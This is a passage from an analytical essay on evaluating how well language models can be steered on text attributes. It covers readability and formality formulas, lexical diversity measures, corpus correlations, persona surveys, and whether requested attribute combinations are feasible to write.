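The grade and the formality score share no inputs. A full stop doesn't change any word's part of speech, and a two-syllable word adds the same amount to the grade whether it is a noun or a verb.

The formulas' scores still tend to rise together, because English nouns are usually longer than the pronouns they replace. Heylighen and Dewaele turn "They destroyed a building" into "The destruction of a building", which raises the formality score from 50 to 100 and syllables per word from 1.5 to 1.6. (Scores for single phrases are only illustrations. A sample probably needs a few hundred words, according to a later paper by the same two researchers, quoted in the documentation of *formality*, a program that computes the score.) But replacing "he" with "the man" raises formality without raising syllables per word.

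In a real example from their appendix, Chang and colleagues prompt two models to make a Reddit post about a friend's goodbye party more formal and easier to read. One is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the other is the same model after they trained it further on steering error.

| | Source | Original model | Further-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables per word | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
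| Words per sentence | 22.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 6.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Formality score | 41.2 | 64.0 | 53.7 |

The appendix mislabels the rise from 1.1 to 1.7 as "words per sentence". The calculation beside it uses the factor 11.8, which applies to syllables per word.

In the further-trained model's rewrite, longer words add 0.3 × 11.8 = 3.5 grades and shorter sentences subtract 10 × 0.39 = 3.9, so the two nearly cancel. The original model lengthened the words twice as much, with phrases like "subsequent to the stroke of midnight", and this added 7.1 grades. It kept the sentences about as long as they were in the post, which subtracted only 0.2.

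Some of the seven-grade rise may have been unavoidable. The original model also raised formality by 22.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the further-trained model, and both rewrites lengthened words by roughly the same amount per point of formality. Cancelling the 7.1-grade rise only by splitting sentences would have required sentences of about four words. *Green Eggs and Ham* averages 5.7, according to Wikipedia's *Flesch–Kincaid readability tests*. The example therefore shows that a moderate rise in formality need not raise a text's grade score. Keeping the score level after a rise in formality as large as the original model's would also require shorter nouns, and nobody has shown that this post could be rewritten that way and still sound natural.

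A second example in the appendix is easier to judge. The prompt was to make a news article about a talent show judge much more informal and change nothing else. The further-trained model added fillers such as "like" and "totally", and the formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4. But the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, because average sentence length grew from 23 to 33 words, which added 3.9 grades, while shorter words took away only 1.2. With those shorter words, 26-word sentences would have kept the grade at 9.9. Informal prose hardly needs longer sentences than that, so the rise in grade looks like a failure of the model.

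The scale can also hide side effects. Chang and colleagues count any value beyond the end of an axis as the endpoint, so the grade of 13.2 counts as 12.9. A text could rise from grade 12.9 to 20 without showing any side effect on difficulty.

### Lexical diversity and length

Longer texts have lower type-token ratios because words like "the" and "of" keep coming back. Heaps' law, an empirical rule about vocabulary growth, puts the number of different words in a text of N words at about V = K × N^β, where K and β are constants for a given kind of text and β is less than 1. Dividing by N gives:

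type-token ratio = V / N = K × N^(β − 1)

Since β − 1 is negative, the ratio falls as N grows. With K = 2 and β = 0.75, picked here because they give plausible counts for short texts, the numbers are:

| Words | Different words | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 106 | 0.53 |
| 400 | 179 | 0.45 |
| 800 | 301 | 0.38 |

Each doubling of a text's length lowers the ratio by 16%. If a user asks a model to double the length of a text and the model continues in exactly the same style, an evaluation based on this ratio will show a side effect on diversity.

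Heaps' law describes how people usually write, so it doesn't rule out a constant ratio. A writer could hold the ratio at 0.53 while going from 200 to 400 words by using 106 new words in the second half instead of the usual 73. But the second half would then have a more varied vocabulary than the first, so the ratio is a poor measure of what someone means by "longer, with the same variety".

MTLD mostly removes the problem by restarting the count partway through the text. A program keeps a running type-token ratio, and when the ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, it ends the chunk and begins a new one. The score is the average chunk length in words. Under the same version of Heaps' law, a chunk ends when 2 × N^(−0.25) = 0.72, which gives N ≈ 60. The score is therefore about 60 whether the text has 200 words or 2,000, because the equation doesn't include total length.

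That derivation assumes the text contains many complete chunks, and short texts don't. Chang and colleagues' length axis starts at 78 words and their diversity axis runs from 44.8 to 128.5, so some texts may end before the first chunk does. The usual rule then counts the leftover as a fraction of a chunk, based on how far its ratio has fallen from 1 towards 0.72. A 78-word text that never reaches the threshold scores 131 if it has 65 different words and 122 if it has 64, so one extra repetition lowers the score by about a tenth of the diversity axis.

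With MTLD, text length barely changes the average score, but scores for short texts are very noisy. A request for a much shorter text can therefore appear to change diversity by chance. An evaluator can measure how length affects the scores without running any model, by cutting human-written texts to 100, 200 and 400 words and comparing their scores.

### Attributes linked by definition

None of Chang and colleagues' four attributes can be calculated from the other three, but larger sets are more likely to include attributes that can be calculated from others. In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2024) trained a small language model to write text that meets numerical targets for up to 40 linguistic attributes, including the number of words, the number of sentences and the average words per sentence. Any two of these three determine the third, so it is impossible to lower the average sentence length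 while keeping both the word count and the sentence count.

Elgaar and Amiri's list also includes the Automated Readability Index, a formula similar to Flesch-Kincaid. Kincaid and colleagues give its original form as 0.50 × words per sentence + 4.71 × characters per word − 21.43. Both inputs are also on the list, so the index cannot be set independently of them.

Elgaar and Amiri cite a low average correlation between pairs of attributes, 0.29, as a sign that the set has little redundancy. But pairwise correlations are a poor way to find a link among three attributes. For example, a text with ten sentences may have 80 words or 300, so sentence count and word count can be only loosely correlated, even though average sentence length is exactly word count divided by sentence count. Writing out every formula in terms of raw counts is a more reliable way to find such links, and it takes an afternoon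 for 40 attributes.

Their experiment on interactions shows how such links affect a model. In each of eight runs, they picked 20 of the 40 attributes at random, gave the model targets for them and generated 2,000 texts. They then compared the model's squared error on one attribute with and without a second attribute among the targets. A target for sentence count reduced the error on words, characters and syllables per sentence. This is expected from the arithmetic, since all three have sentence count as their denominator.

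A target for the share of unique words had the opposite effect, increasing the error on total words, readability and the typical age at which people learn the words. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that high diversity inherently trades off against length and simple vocabulary. The Heaps' law calculation offers some support, since a high share of unique words gets harder to maintain as a text grows.

However, the combinations they requested were possible, because they took all the targets for each test item from a single real text of at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The extra error therefore reflects the model's limits, at least for these requests. The published effects are also scaled so that the strongest one for each attribute equals 1, which hides how large any conflict was. Because the model was writing freely, the results don't show whether a usable rewrite of a particular text,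 such as a consent form, could have the same values.

### Formula scores and readers' judgments

If the formulas are independent, they don't rule out a text with the requested scores. But it may be impossible to write that text fluently with the same content, and readers may not agree with the scores.

In the original data for the Flesch-Kincaid grade, the formula misses a passage's tested grade by 2.1 grades on average. Kincaid and colleagues deleted every fifth word from 18 passages and asked the Navy personnel to fill the gaps. A passage's tested grade was the reading level at which half the readers got at least 35% of the missing words right. The formula is off by more than one grade for 13 of the 18 passages, although Kincaid and colleagues describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade. A passage about rope tested at grade 16.1, but the formula scored it at 11.8. One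 about when to salute tested at 5.8, and the formula scored it at 9.3.

An error of that size is about 0.2 on Chang and colleagues' difficulty axis, as large as the biggest change they describe as "slight". Comparing two versions of the same text should remove some of the error, because the topic stays the same, but not the error that comes from splitting sentences just to improve the score. *The Fewer Splits are Better* (2023) notes that earlier research on sentence splitting had mostly asked people whether the result looked simpler. It asked them whether the result was easier to read, and fewer splits did better, even though every additional split improves the formula's score.

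*Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4* (Trott and Rivière, 2024) gives better evidence that a text's readability for actual readers can change without much change in its length. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote 100 short passages to be easier or harder while keeping roughly the same length. On a scale from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), 59 people gave the easier versions an average of 4.48, the originals 3.97 and the harder versions 2.50, so making a passage easier didn't require cutting it heavily. But Trott and Rivière didn't check whether the rewrites were faithful, and some of the easier versions may have been more like "The drug may harm your blood" than the explanation about platelets.

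The formality score has similar limits, because word classes are only part of what people mean by "formal". *A New Measure of Text Formality* compared several measures with people's judgments of 1,158 texts by Mao Zedong, from conversations to official documents. A model that combined features of language, discourse and psychology matched those judgments better than earlier formality measures. A language model could therefore reach a target score by adding nouns and still sound odd to the user.

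Chang and colleagues tried to validate their measures by having a Llama model compare each rewrite with its source. The model's judgments about the direction of change matched the formulas 73% of the time for both difficulty and formality, and 67% for diversity. They matched only 84% of the time for length, which can be counted exactly, although the prompt asked which text was more "verbose", not which was longer. Because the model's judgments are this rough, the mismatches could be errors in either the formulas or the judgments.

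The Reddit rewrite shows why human readers are still necessary. By the formula, the further-trained model's version is slightly easier to read than the original post. Yet the model replaced "the girl i like" with "The individual I have a romantic interest in", which few people would call easier. It also left out the fact that she was going to the party, and neither formula accounts for omitted facts.

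## What corpora and surveys show about attributes that occur together

The formulas allow text to be both formal and easy to read, so the next step is to examine text that people have already written. Corpora, which are large collections of real text, show which attributes usually occur together and how strongly they are correlated. They also contain rare combinations. A single notice that is both formal and easy to read proves that English allows the combination, though not that every notice could be rewritten that way. Failing to find such a notice is much weaker evidence that the combination is impossible.

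### Why features come in groups

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber described multidimensional analysis, a method for finding these links. A program counts 67 features of vocabulary and grammar in each text. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then groups features whose frequencies rise and fall together, and the linguist works out what each group is for. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which applies the method to models, lists six of these groups, called dimensions, for English.

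Dimension 1 runs from "involved" to "informational" text. Involved text has many contractions and pronouns, uses "do" in place of other verbs ("I do too") and drops "that" ("I think he left"). Informational text has many nouns, prepositions and adjectives, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Reading difficulty, formality and lexical diversity, three of the attributes that Chang and colleagues measure, therefore lie partly along this dimension.

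The University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* traces the dimension to the speaker's purpose and to whether the speaker produces the text in real time or can edit it. Friends chatting don't have time to pack facts into long noun phrases, or need to, because the listener can ask questions. Someone writing a report has time to edit, and the reader can't ask. Contractions and pronouns therefore occur together because both suit the same situation, not because contractions cause pronouns.

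Biber (2009), in *Corpus-Based and Corpus-driven Analyses of Language Variation and Use*, extends this explanation to language in general. People choose features that fit the context, and other combinations that are possible in theory "rarely occur". If so, unusual situations should produce exceptions. A personal letter is chatty although its writer has time to edit, and a live traffic report is full of facts although the presenter speaks in real time. A housing charity's notice has to be both official and readable for people who struggle with long words. Few organizations write for that situation, so such notices may be scarce even if they are easy to write.

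Intuition about how often language features occur is a poor substitute for counting them. Biber reports that when hundreds of linguists were asked which verb form is most common in English conversation, the overwhelming majority chose the progressive ("I was running"). Simple forms ("I ran") are more than 20 times as common. An evaluator who excuses a side effect because two attributes seem naturally linked could easily be as wrong.

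Models do not fully reproduce the human pattern. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared model-written conversation with real British conversation on Dimension 1 and found that every model's text was less involved than the human text.

### Correlation and support

The support of two attributes is the set of combinations that occur. Even when two attributes correlate at 0.8, every combination can still occur. Suppose formality and difficulty both follow bell curves and correlate that strongly. The table gives the share of texts that would be both more formal and easier than average, and the number to expect among 8,303 texts, the size of Chang and colleagues' collection.

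| More formal and easier than average by | Share of texts | Expected among 8,303 |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 10.2% | 850 |
| More than half a standard deviation each | 0.64% | 53 |
| More than one standard deviation each | 0.006% | 0.5 |

A tenth of the texts go against the correlation. The example is constructed so that the most extreme combination exists, but a collection of this size would probably contain no instances of it. Its absence would therefore not prove that it is impossible.

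A weak correlation also doesn't prove that a combination is possible, as the earlier example of word count, sentence count and average sentence length shows.

Political opinions are strongly linked to ideology, but many people hold combinations that go against the link. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) took the ten beliefs most strongly associated with liberals and the ten most strongly associated with conservatives in a Pew survey of Americans. Of the people who called themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5% held at least one of the other side's ten beliefs.

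### What an empty cell means

Whether a cell is empty also depends on how finely the evaluator describes the texts. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, met this problem in causal inference. Suppose a company wants to learn from its old emails whether polite ones get faster replies than rude ones. It has to compare emails that are otherwise alike, so for every kind of email it needs both polite and rude examples. Statisticians call this condition overlap:

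0 < P(polite | everything held constant) < 1

If the analyst holds the whole text constant, overlap fails. The wording determines the tone, so the probability of a given tone is always 0 or 1. Gui and Veitch call this violation only apparent, because the comparison doesn't need the whole text. They divide a text into a part that reflects only its tone, a part that reflects only other things such as the topic, and a part that reflects both. Once the analyst drops the part that reflects only tone, overlap has to hold only for the other two parts.

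The same reasoning applies to a search for feasible rewrites. A corpus may well contain both polite and rude emails about late invoices, even though no polite email has exactly the same words as a rude one. If all the emails about late invoices are rude, overlap fails and the company can't estimate the effect from its records. But the likely reason is that people who chase late invoices are annoyed. The probability in the formula describes what these writers did, and they could have written politely instead.

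Text that reflects both tone and topic is harder to handle. A polite email about a late invoice might thank the customer for past orders, while a rude one would not. Gui and Veitch hold such text fixed and estimate only the rest of the effect. A steering evaluation must similarly choose whether to count the added thanks as part of the politeness or as a side effect on content.

An evaluator can estimate how strongly content determines an attribute by training a classifier to predict the attribute from the content. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to predict from a news article alone whether its headline was long or short. It was 73% accurate, compared with 64% for always predicting "long". Content and length are therefore linked, but 103 college students wrote both long and short headlines for articles in the same collection, so people can write headlines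 that don't follow this pattern.

The small model that Chai and colleagues trained on these headlines had more trouble, producing the requested length 89.6% of the time when the request matched the original headline and 64.1% when it asked for the opposite. They then had the model write the missing headlines, kept those of the right length and retrained it on the larger set. On articles with headlines of both lengths, its success rate rose from 78.0% to 82.5%. The correlation in the training data was therefore part of the cause, though most of the failures remained.

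A steering method can also miss a combination of attributes that exists. Earlier methods often combined two attributes by averaging the typical text of each. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) points out that two kinds of text may overlap only among their atypical examples, in which case the average falls outside the overlap. The paper's method searches for the overlap directly. Its average score for expressing the requested attributes was at least 7.3% better than earlier methods' on combinations of sentiment, topic and non-toxicity.

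### The residual regression

Chang and colleagues tried to separate links already present in their source texts from links that the model added. They used all the rewrites from a run in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made 128 attempts at each of the 2,048 requests, roughly 262,000 texts. The analysis had four steps:

1. Predict each attribute of the output from the source text's value, the requested values and an intercept for each source text. The intercept absorbs any tendency of one source to produce, say, unusually long rewrites.
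2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value. What is left is the residual. If the regression predicts a difficulty of 0.5 and the output scores 0.6, the residual is +0.1.
3. Calculate the correlation between the residuals of each pair of attributes. A positive correlation means that rewrites that are harder than predicted also tend to be, for example, more formal than predicted.
4. Compare these correlations with those between the same attributes in the source texts.

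Several attributes were positively correlated in the source texts, and many of these correlations changed sign in the residuals. Chang and colleagues, who call their investigation small-scale, say this suggests that the model adds correlations of its own.

The main difficulty is that the residuals leave out most of the side effects. The regression predicts formality from both requested difficulty and requested formality. If the model raises formality by 0.2 whenever a user asks for harder text, that rise is included in the coefficient on requested difficulty and not in the residual. The coefficients would therefore measure side effects better than the residuals do. The residuals contain the remaining variation, such as differences between attempts at the same request and any nonlinear response to the request.

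The change of sign is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the source correlations compare different texts, while the residuals mostly compare rewrites of the same text. News articles might be both longer and more formal than Reddit posts, which would make length and formality correlate positively across sources. But if an editor rewrote one news article several times, the longer versions might be less formal, because spelling things out takes more verbs and pronouns, and the correlation would then change sign without any model being involved.

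The source correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 64 texts. At that sample size, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.25, so some correlations could have the wrong sign by chance. Chang and colleagues also favoured rare combinations when sampling the sources, which makes the correlations weaker than in ordinary text.

Even a reliable residual correlation could be unavoidable, because the regression removes the influence of the source and the request but not the constraints of the language. If explaining "thrombocytopenia" makes a consent form both longer and easier to read, rewrites by any careful writer would show that link in their residuals. Running the same regression on people's rewrites would help to show whether the correlation is unavoidable. The analysis covers only one small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about other models.

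Further training gives better evidence that the model's link between difficulty and formality can be broken. Before training, the same Llama model's mean orthogonality was 0.216 when a request moved the two attributes in the same direction and 0.330 when it moved them in opposite directions. After Chang and colleagues trained it on requests for one attribute at a time, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap almost vanished, mainly because the model got worse at same-direction requests. This is consistent with the link having helped the model when users wanted both changes.

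### Survey answers as a reference for personas

Many steering requests describe a person and ask the model to write or answer as that person would. Surveys are a good reference for these personas because they record how real people combine traits. Liu and colleagues call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data. An example is a liberal who supports more military spending. They asked seven models to write statements for personas with a demographic trait and a stance. GPT-4 then judged which of two opposing stances each statement supported. The table shows how often the statements supported the requested stance.

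| Subject of the stance | Stance alone | Usual pairing | Incongruous pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap between usual and incongruous pairings is 9.7 percentage points. The models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now outdated, but the design is still useful because GPT-4 checked only the stance. A model could have succeeded by ignoring the word "liberal" and writing what it wrote when given only the stance, so nothing in the language made the 16-point drop in politics unavoidable. Part of the drop may come from the task, which asked for statements that the persona would accept and others would reject, since a typical liberal opinion could seem to fit that description.

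When a persona names only a party, the user has left its other opinions open. People's opinions correlate, so the fair baseline is the correlation found in people, not zero. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the demographic profiles, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's answers. The same ratio between two separate human samples was 0.98 to 1.08, so sampling error explains almost none of the excess.

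GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest ratio. It answered all the questions in one go, which may have encouraged consistency, so the comparison with the two smaller models isn't quite even. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, also found no benefit from size in four other models. In one of their examples, politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports the same kind of exaggeration in the link between believing misinformation and sharing it. People often share things they don't fully believe, for social or strategic reasons, but belief and sharing are much more closely linked in simulated respondents' answers.

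Steering one trait sometimes moves another in the opposite direction from what human correlations would predict. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) steered models towards and away from each of the Big Five personality traits and recorded how the other four changed. According to one well-known account of human personality, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism go together, as do extraversion and openness. Only 46% of the cases matched this pattern, and no language model matched it in every case. The test was strict, since a match required all four traits to change in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The correlations in the models therefore resemble the human ones, but not closely enough for human correlations to account for every side effect of steering.

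Reducing a correlation is not the same as improving control, because random answers also reduce it. If two answers contain independent noise, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the correlation between two answers by the same respondent to the same question. If it is 0.5 for each of two questions, a true correlation of 0.6 between them shows up as 0.3. Bang and colleagues found that common remedies, such as telling the model that people hold mixed views or making its sampling more random, weakened correlations mainly by lowering reliability. On one survey, a Qwen model with these remedies had 33% to 59% of the reliability of people who answered again ten days later. A steering benchmark that rewarded weak links between formality and difficulty could similarly give a high score to a model whose formality varied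 at random.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona stable peculiarities, such as a low interest in politics or views on one issue to the left of the party's. They then adjusted the answers to match each party's totals among a separate half of the survey's respondents. On the same survey, the Qwen model's correlations differed from the human ones by 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two human samples, and its reliability was 95% of the human level. Ordinary personas that were given the same adjustment and made to answer about as consistently differed from the human correlations by 2.24 to 2.54. At least part of the excess correlation was therefore avoidable, since the same model produced less of it when the prompt described a less stereotypical person.

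## Showing that a requested combination can be written

Someone has to rewrite a particular notice to find out whether it can be both formal and easy to read, because a corpus can't show whether an editor could do it. One acceptable version proves that the request is feasible, no matter who wrote it or how many drafts it took. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that the request is infeasible, though the evidence gets stronger with more attempts.

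Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of producing a suitable rewrite each time it tries. The chance that n independent attempts all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance of success per attempt | All 8 attempts miss | All 128 attempts miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | Under 0.001% |
| 1% | 92% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 88% |

Xu and colleagues allow eight attempts in ComplexIF, which will usually miss a rewrite that the model finds once in a hundred tries. Even after 128 failures in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that this model succeeds less than about 2.3% of the time. A better model or a patient editor might still produce the rewrite on the first try.

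### Goals the model has already produced

One way to avoid impossible requests is to ask only for things the model has already written. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, built a test on this idea. They start from a user's satisfaction with an output. Let B be the highest satisfaction that any possible output could give, M the highest that any output of this model could give, and U what the user actually gets. The total shortfall then splits in two:

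B − U = (B − M) + (M − U)

The producibility gap, B − M, is what the user loses because the model can't produce the ideal output. The steerability gap, M − U, is what the user loses because the prompts don't elicit the best output the model can produce. When the housing charity doesn't get a formal but easy-to-read notice, the loss is part of the producibility gap if no prompt would produce one, and part of the steerability gap if some prompt would but the charity never finds it.

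To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues sample an output from a model, show it to a person, and ask that person to get the same model to reproduce it. The model has already produced that output, so the producibility gap is zero.

The test covered ten image models, with 277 people and 554 goal images. Each person saw a goal image but not the caption behind it, and had five attempts at prompting. Separate raters found the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time and were very satisfied only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

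In a smaller study, five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in a given style and tone. Then 62 people tried to recover 118 of the rewrites. Raters were very satisfied with about 18% of the results. Practice didn't help, as the last headline was closer to the goal than the first only 47% of the time.

Part of the gap in these results comes from how well people describe what they want, so the models aren't necessarily at fault even though the requests were possible. When Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o reword people's first image prompts without seeing the goal or the resulting image, this alone achieved 52% of the improvement that people made in the same number of attempts. In another experiment, people picked from variations that the model suggested instead of writing new prompts. With suggestions tuned by further training, the final image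 beat the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for people who rewrote their prompts. Both conditions used the same image model, so the method of asking made a large difference.

The headline test is also stricter than most steering requests. A rewrite could match the goal's tone exactly and still be rated poorly for using different words, and people were not allowed to type words that appeared only in the goal. The test's 18% is therefore a poor estimate of how often users who want "more formal but easier" would be satisfied.

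The sampling idea carries over well to text attributes. An evaluator could have a model rewrite a consent form, measure the result's length, difficulty and formality, and use those values as the target for a new request. If the rewrite is acceptable, that combination of values is feasible for that form. Elgaar and Amiri took their targets from real texts, so those combinations are also known to be possible, but the texts were not rewrites of a given source.

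The drawback is that sampled goals reflect what the model usually produces. Suppose a model makes a notice both more formal and easier in one of every 200 rewrites. A sample of 118 goals would then have a 55% chance of containing no such case, which would leave the request that the housing charity cares about untested. The test is also easier for a model with a narrower range of outputs. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable. When they restricted an image model to fewer random seeds (the numbers that set its starting noise), it became easier to steer but could produce a smaller range of images.

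An evaluator can reduce both problems by pooling rewrites from several models and people, then choosing targets evenly across the goal space instead of in proportion to how often they occur. Much of the material already exists, since the largest run by Chang and colleagues produced 4,096 rewrites of every source. Each acceptable rewrite shows that its combination of difficulty, formality, diversity and length is feasible for that source, regardless of which combination was requested.

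### Requests that nobody has shown to be feasible

Chang and colleagues, by contrast, only kept each requested attribute within its own range. For a source at 0.8 on formality, they could request a rise of 0.1 to 0.2 or a fall of up to 0.7, but not a rise of 0.5. They assumed that three such changes can occur together in one text. They state this assumption in the derivation of their training method, where they treat the attributes as independent and every target as reachable from every source.

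Difficulty and formality have been defended as independent because their formulas use different inputs. That is correct, but whether a requested combination can be written also depends on the source's content. For example, lengthening a 100-word Reddit post by 0.6 on the length axis requires about 860 more words. The post doesn't contain enough information to fill them, so a writer can reach the target only by padding or inventing details.

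Their loose content check permits both. It only requires the two texts to "very broadly" discuss the same topics or events, so the request may well be feasible. It would not be feasible if the source were a 100-word dosage instruction and the rewrite had to add nothing false or distracting. Because the same target can be feasible in one task and impossible in another, a benchmark's designers have to define an acceptable rewrite before they can call any request feasible.

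### What searching and training found

Chang and colleagues looked for better rewrites in two ways. The simpler is best-of-N sampling, in which a model answers the same request N times and a program keeps the answer with the lowest steering error.

On the main test, with four attributes, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's median error fell to 0.404 when it was given four attempts. This is lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 on a single attempt, so the small model was capable of better rewrites than it usually gave. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so the five doublings from 4 attempts to 128 can't have brought it below about 0.25. The remaining error could come from infeasible requests or from the model's limited writing ability, and more sampling from the same model is a poor way to find out which.

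The other method was reinforcement learning. The model writes many rewrites, a program measures the steering error of each one, and training makes rewrites with low error more likely. Chang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 3,072 requests in a space with only difficulty and formality, changing one attribute at a time, and tested it on 64 new source texts with 16 requests each. They also trained versions scored only on miscalibration or only on orthogonality. The table gives the means.

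| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original model, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

(Their text gives the trained model's orthogonality as 0.121, but in their table that figure belongs to best-of-128.)

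The trained model's average error on a single attempt, 0.119, is far below the original model's error with the best of 128 attempts. Many requests that the original failed to meet in 128 attempts were therefore feasible by the formulas. The original missed them because it mostly made light edits, and sampling it more mostly produced more light edits. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which an exact copy scores 1, its rewrites averaged 0.864 against the source. Picking the best of 128 lowered this to 0.761, and training lowered it to 0.529.

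The model trained only to avoid sideways movement almost eliminated it, but its miscalibration was 1.463, worse than the 1 it would have scored by returning the source unchanged. Proving that a request is feasible requires a single rewrite that makes the requested change and avoids the side effect.

Training didn't remove the side effects. Orthogonality measures sideways movement as a share of total movement. That share is about the same after training, but the trained model moves much further than the original, so its sideways movement is probably larger in absolute terms. The low steering error shows that the trained model now makes most of the requested change, which the original mostly did not.

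### Whether training separated the attributes

Chang and colleagues also claim that training disentangled difficulty from formality, meaning that the model could now control each without moving the other. They tested this with requests to change both at once, which the model had not seen in training. The gap in mean orthogonality between anti-correlated and correlated requests fell from 0.114 to 0.005.

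As the previous section reported, this was mainly because the model got worse at correlated requests. On anti-correlated requests, which need separate control, it improved by only 0.013, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 to 0.40. A model with separate control would score equally on both kinds of request, but so would a model that was equally bad at both.

A more basic problem is that orthogonality can't measure side effects here, because the space has only two attributes and these requests change both. In the earlier decomposition, u is zero and the whole score measures imbalance between the two requested changes. The trained model's orthogonality averages 0.32 on both kinds of request, which for two equal requested changes means that one attribute moved about half as far as the other. The comparison therefore shows only that training made the imbalance similar for both kinds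 of request.

Copying may also distort the figures. In the single-attribute test, the original model sometimes returned the source word for word, and a copy counts as zero orthogonality. If it also copied some texts in the two-attribute test, its scores before training make its control look better than it was, and training may have helped more than the averages suggest. Reporting the difficulty and formality errors separately for each kind of request, without the copies, would answer the question more directly.

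A single good example could still prove that an anti-correlated request is feasible. Chang and colleagues print one example, a rewrite of a Reddit post about a goodbye party, which they picked because its orthogonality improved the most. Formality rose by 0.435, well within what the prompt asked for. Difficulty fell by only 0.02, though a request to make a text easier, without the word "slightly", meant a fall of at least 0.2. The rewrite therefore doesn't meet the request to make the post easier, and nobody has yet shown that the combination in the prompt can be written.

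### Whether the rewrite is acceptable

The reward in this training consisted of the two formula scores and a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. It had no term for meaning or natural style, so a model trained this way will learn whatever wording changes the scores most easily, and people may never use that wording.

The celebrity news article's formality score fell to the bottom of the axis after the rewrite, almost exactly as requested, so by the formula a much more informal version is certainly feasible.

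The model reached the requested level of informality by raising adverbs from 4.3% to 14.2% of the words and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%. The rewrite opens with "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". A reader can still follow the story, and the prompt had told the model to accept an unnatural or awkward result, so within this benchmark the rewrite counts as proof that the combination can be written. An editor who wanted a relaxed version for a youth magazine would reject it, and for that editor it doesn't prove that the requested informality is attainable. Words like "like" and "totally" affect the formality score as much as any other way of sounding casual, so a less irritating rewrite might have had to change the score less.

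A feasibility test should therefore check the content as well as the target score. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which models rewrote 20 articles for four school grades, from fourth to tenth, and the evaluation recorded both the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the percentage of source sentences whose meaning was preserved. A test that set a minimum for that percentage would reject "The drug may harm your blood" as a simplified risk warning.

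The same test required models to keep up to two specific terms in each text, such as a teacher might want to introduce. This is realistic, but it can make a low grade level hard to reach. Using "photosynthesis" five times in 100 words, in place of a one-syllable word, adds about 2.4 grade levels. A fair benchmark would have to include a check that the fourth-grade version can still be written with the term in it.

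### How far the source limits the result

If some texts are harder to simplify than others, the same request will be feasible for one source and not for another. *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?* (Farajidizaji, Raina and Gales, 2023) measured how strongly the result depends on the source. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model rewrote 4,724 passages for eight audiences, from 11-year-olds to professionals. The paper scored the results on Flesch reading ease, which uses the same inputs as the Flesch-Kincaid grade but gives easier texts higher scores. Most scores fall between 0 and 100.

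The models usually put the eight versions in the right order, but versions of harder sources were still harder to read. When GPT-3.5 wrote for 11-year-olds, with a target score of 95, the output's score was on average 0.36 times the source's score plus 50.3. With the same instruction, a source scoring 20 therefore led to an output scoring about 57, and a source scoring 80 to one scoring about 79.

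Farajidizaji and colleagues treat this dependence on the source text as a failure, since an ideal system would reach the target from any source. But a careful human writer might show some of it too, because a passage about enzymes has fewer easy words available than one about a picnic. The researchers' follow-up suggests that at least a little of the dependence was avoidable. When GPT-3.5 rewrote its own output with the same prompt, the text that started at a readability score of 20 reached about 61, while the one that started at 80 hardly moved. The second pass may have lost content, though, and larger changes in readability generally came with lower similarity in meaning.

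In *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification*, Barayan, Camacho-Collados and Alva-Manchego (2024) had models rewrite difficult English sentences for levels B1, A2 and A1 of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a scale of language proficiency from A1 for beginners to C2. Three people with experience teaching English as a second language rated 90 rewrites by GPT-4 Turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They also judged whether each source sentence could be brought to the target level at all.

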